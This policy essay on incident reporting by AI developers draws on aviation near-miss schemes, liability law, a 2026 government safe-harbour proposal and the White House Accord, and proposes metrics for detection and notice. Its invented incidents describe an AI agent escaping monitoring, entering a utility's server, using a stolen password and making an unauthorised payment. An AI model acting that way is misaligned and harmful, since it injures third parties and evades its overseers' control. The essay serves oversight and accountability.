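On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots never received the warning.

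The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded with a programme for reporting close calls. Pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 the space agency NASA, which has no power over them, took over the reports. A pilot, controller or mechanic sends NASA an account of what went wrong. Analysts may call with questions, and they remove the names before publishing what others can use. The FAA generally won't fine or suspend someone for an unintentional violation that the person reported within ten days. This protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

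Several of these features would suit AI. The body that receives reports should have no power to punish, which favours NIST over a regulator. A short deadline encourages people to report before they know whether they will be caught. Excluding accidents and deliberate acts keeps the scheme from protecting the worst conduct. Individual engineers should also be able to report without their employer's permission.

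Anonymity would work much less well for AI developers than it does in aviation. NASA receives around 100,000 reports a year from across a large industry, so a report without names could have come from almost anyone. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, and an engineer at one of them might recognise a rival from two sentences about its test environment. Protection from penalties would also help developers less. Pilots mainly fear losing their licence, and the FAA can promise not to take it. Developers have no licence to lose, and no single American agency controls the lawsuits, foreign regulators and bad publicity they fear. Developers may also not know about an AI agent's near-miss if nobody has read the log, whereas pilots usually notice their own.

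Aviation combines confidential reports with a separate board that investigates accidents whether or not the airline wants it to. Dixon and Frase found that in health care, where much reporting has been voluntary, some incidents went unreported and analysts couldn't compare the data. They recommend combining compulsory, voluntary and public reporting. For frontier AI, that would mean a duty to report serious events alongside a protected channel for events like Monday's.

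### Candour and liability

The after-action report that would help other developers most would also be the most useful to a plaintiff's lawyer. To win a negligence claim, the water company would have to show, roughly, that Example AI should have foreseen the harm and didn't take reasonable care. A sentence such as "Monday's alarm went to a queue that nobody read until Friday" supports both points. Without any record of Monday's alarm, Example AI could argue that Thursday's escape surprised everyone.

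A log of near-misses therefore increases a company's legal risk if nobody acts on it. This gives careful companies a reason to review the log regularly, but it also gives careless ones a reason to stop keeping it. Hoefer adds that courts could use such records to distinguish foreseeable failures from new ones, which would help a developer that had responded sensibly to an unprecedented event.

Companies often try to avoid the problem by having a lawyer commission the investigation. But legal privilege doesn't cover the underlying facts, and a company can lose the privilege by sharing the report widely. In 2020 a US federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security firm's report on its data breach, partly because the bank would have needed a similar report even without a lawsuit.

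In US federal courts, a plaintiff generally can't use a company's repairs after an incident to prove that the company was negligent. Many courts don't extend this protection to the investigation that explained why the repairs were needed. A company therefore has little reason to delay repairs for fear of seeming to admit fault, but it has some reason to keep its explanation of the problem vague.

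A workable compromise is to write two documents. One is a factual record of times, actions, settings and who knew what at each stage, written on the assumption that a judge will read it. It contains no guesses about blame and no words like "reckless". The other is the lawyers' advice on liability. The liaison takes the lessons for other developers from the factual record. Those developers need to know how the agent got through, so the liaison leaves out internal history such as which engineer missed the alarm.

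This removes much of the conflict for information sharing, but it does little for an independent investigation, which has to establish who missed the alarm and why. Deleting the record doesn't solve the problem, because a court can penalise a company for destroying evidence once a lawsuit is likely.

### The Super Intelligence Force's offer of protection

The US government has begun to address this conflict, but mainly for the victims of attacks. On 12 November the Super Intelligence Force discussed how infrastructure companies could describe weaknesses and attacks without fear of legal consequences, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026). It then recommended limiting the regulatory liability of companies hit by AI-driven cyberattacks. Its main request was that federal agencies give at least 12 months of regulatory flexibility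 to companies that voluntarily report weaknesses and incidents in good faith, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which relays a newsletter from the think tank CSIS. The Force also argued that existing security standards may be out of date, and asked for less duplication between reporting rules.

The White House followed this with a memo to agencies on 7 December. Geller (2026), in *White House pushes regulators to boost voluntary cybersecurity information sharing*, quotes its instruction that they "immediately review their existing policies and authorities" on weaknesses, incidents and reporting. They must then take any lawful steps that will encourage companies to share information with the government and each other. Stan (2026), in *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months to boost cyber threat*, reports that this sharing includes incidents companies have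 no duty to disclose, and that agencies should propose ways to ease the liability that can come from reporting.

The day after the memo, there was no public sign that any agency had changed a rule. Until one does, a liaison can't promise the company's lawyers any new protection. If the 2015 information-sharing law lapses on 11 December, companies will lose their main statutory protection just as agencies start asking them to share more. As Reuters notes, that law also protects defensive monitoring that might otherwise break wiretapping rules.

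A federal agency can decide not to fine a utility, but it can't stop the utility's customers from suing. The proposal also seems to leave out developers whose own agents misbehave. In the invented case, the water company might get protection for admitting that it had left a password in public code, while Example AI might get none for admitting that it had ignored Monday's alarm. The Force has taken a harsher line with developers, warning in October that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", as Stan reported. GovAI would test safe harbours for developers too, and the same reasoning applies, since they have at least as much to hide.

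Protecting companies that report incidents can excuse negligence. A utility that has ignored warnings about factory passwords for three years could wait for a break-in, report it promptly and avoid a penalty, while a competitor that paid for better security gains nothing. The memo only partly addresses this problem. Stan writes that companies remain responsible for repairing the weaknesses they report and strengthening their defences, which deals with future carelessness but not with the three years of ignored warnings.

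An agency would do better to protect the report than the conduct it describes. It could promise not to use a voluntary report as evidence, but still penalise negligence that it can prove in other ways. It could also exclude companies that knew of a dangerous weakness and did nothing, and end the protection if a company misses its own repair date. Some companies with something serious to hide would then stay silent, but a scheme that protected them too would give up a lot of accountability to get their information.

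### What the White House Accord lets others check

Someone also has to check the developer's own account of how well it handles incidents. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers:

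1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, and keep them from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls, monitoring and detection work and that staff repair the problems they find.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that repairs happen.

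The accord creates no new legal duty, so a company that neglects the audits would break a public promise but not the law. Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

The second and fourth layers suit the liaison's work on repairs because they give two groups of people a reason to ask whether a promised repair happened. The board committee is also a natural group for the liaison to approach when the security department was at fault. But the four layers are mostly about controlling models, so an auditor could confirm that the gateway works without ever asking how long the water company waited for a call.

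A developer can close this gap by having its auditor review the liaison's work too. The auditor should choose a few incidents from the raw logs, not from the liaison's own list, which will omit any event that nobody reported. The auditor should then call the affected parties and ask when they first heard, whether the notice was correct and whether anyone told them about the repair. The auditor works for the company, so the report may still be lenient, but leniency is harder when a victim says that nobody ever called.

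### Five measures and how they mislead

Healey's test for incident reports, that each should serve a stated decision, is a good one for statistics too. Five measures can help a manager decide where to spend money and effort:

- **Detection time** runs from the event until someone at the developer first sees a sign of it.
- **Notice time** runs from detection until the first notice to the affected party.
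- **Acknowledged share** is the number of notices that a person confirmed, divided by the number sent.
- **Corrections** are statements to outsiders that the developer later had to change.
- **Confirmed repairs** are those that someone outside the responsible team has tested, divided by all the repairs promised.

Here are five invented incidents from one quarter at Example AI:

| Incident | Detection time | Notice time | Notices acknowledged | Corrections | Repairs confirmed |
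|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Login to a utility's server | 2 hours | 3 hours | 1 of 1 | 2 | 3 of 3 |
| False form on a government site | 1,440 hours (60 days) | 20 hours | 1 of 1 | 0 | 1 of 2 |
| Failed logins at 20 companies | 24 hours | 30 hours | 8 of 20 | 0 | 1 of 1 |
| Use of a stolen password at a small firm | 5 hours | 4 hours | 1 of 1 | 1 | 2 of 4 |
| Unauthorised payment | 1 hour | 2 hours | 1 of 1 | 0 | 1 of 2 |
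| **All five** | **Median 5, mean 294** | **Median 4, mean 12** | **12 of 24** | **3** | **8 of 12** |

The median detection time was 5 hours, which looks excellent, but the false form alone raised the mean to 294. Across all five cases, 96 percent of the delay came before detection, which suggests that the company should spend its money on monitoring. Without the form, 55 percent of the delay came after detection, so the liaison's own work becomes the slightly bigger problem. A manager who saw only one average would miss one of these problems.

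A worse problem is that mean detection time leaves out incidents nobody detects. Suppose engineers found the false form only because they review old logs every quarter, and the company cancels the review to save money. In an otherwise identical quarter, the report to the board would look better because the false form went undetected. Recorded incidents would fall from five to four, mean detection time would drop from 294 hours to 8, and confirmed repairs would rise from 67 to 70 percent.

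Counts of reports can mislead in the other direction. The public AI Incident Database held 2,813 reports in September 2023, but Dixon and Frase note that the reports covered only 547 incidents. A jump in reports may mean that one event drew a lot of attention.

To measure detection itself, the company can stage harmless escapes without warning the people on duty. If they catch 12 of 20, the detection rate is about 60 percent, and five detected incidents suggest about eight real ones (5 / 0.6). This estimate is rough because staged escapes may be easier to spot than real ones, and because with only 20 trials the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36 to 81 percent, which puts the number of real incidents between about 6 and 14. The detection rate is still useful because it is the only one of these figures that gets worse when monitoring does.

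Notice time depends on when the company decides it "detected" the event. If the company counts from the day an engineer understands a strange log entry, rather than the day somebody first sees it, the liaison can look days faster. The clock should start at the first sighting and stop only when a person confirms the notice.

The acknowledged share of 50 percent is not alarming, because the 12 notices without a reply all concerned failed logins, and all four parties whose systems the agent had changed or entered replied. A liaison could also raise the share by not writing to companies that are hard to reach. Dividing by the number of parties in the logs, instead of the number of notices sent, prevents this. If the logs contain two more companies that never received a notice, the share falls to 12 of 26, or 46 percent.

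A low number of corrections may mean that the notices were accurate, that they were too vague to be wrong, or that nobody checked them. The utility's case involved two corrections, yet the liaison called within three hours and the company completed every repair. Punishing the liaison for those corrections would encourage slower, vaguer notices. It is more useful to record whether the developer or the recipient found each error first, and how long the recipient relied on the incorrect information.

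A company can easily raise its percentage of confirmed repairs by promising less. One that promises 3 easy repairs and confirms them all scores 100 percent, while one that promises 12 and confirms 8 scores 67 percent. The percentage also counts a new message template the same as a new gateway. A list of the four repairs still open would be more useful to the board committee, with each repair's owner, its original date and what an agent could do until it is confirmed.
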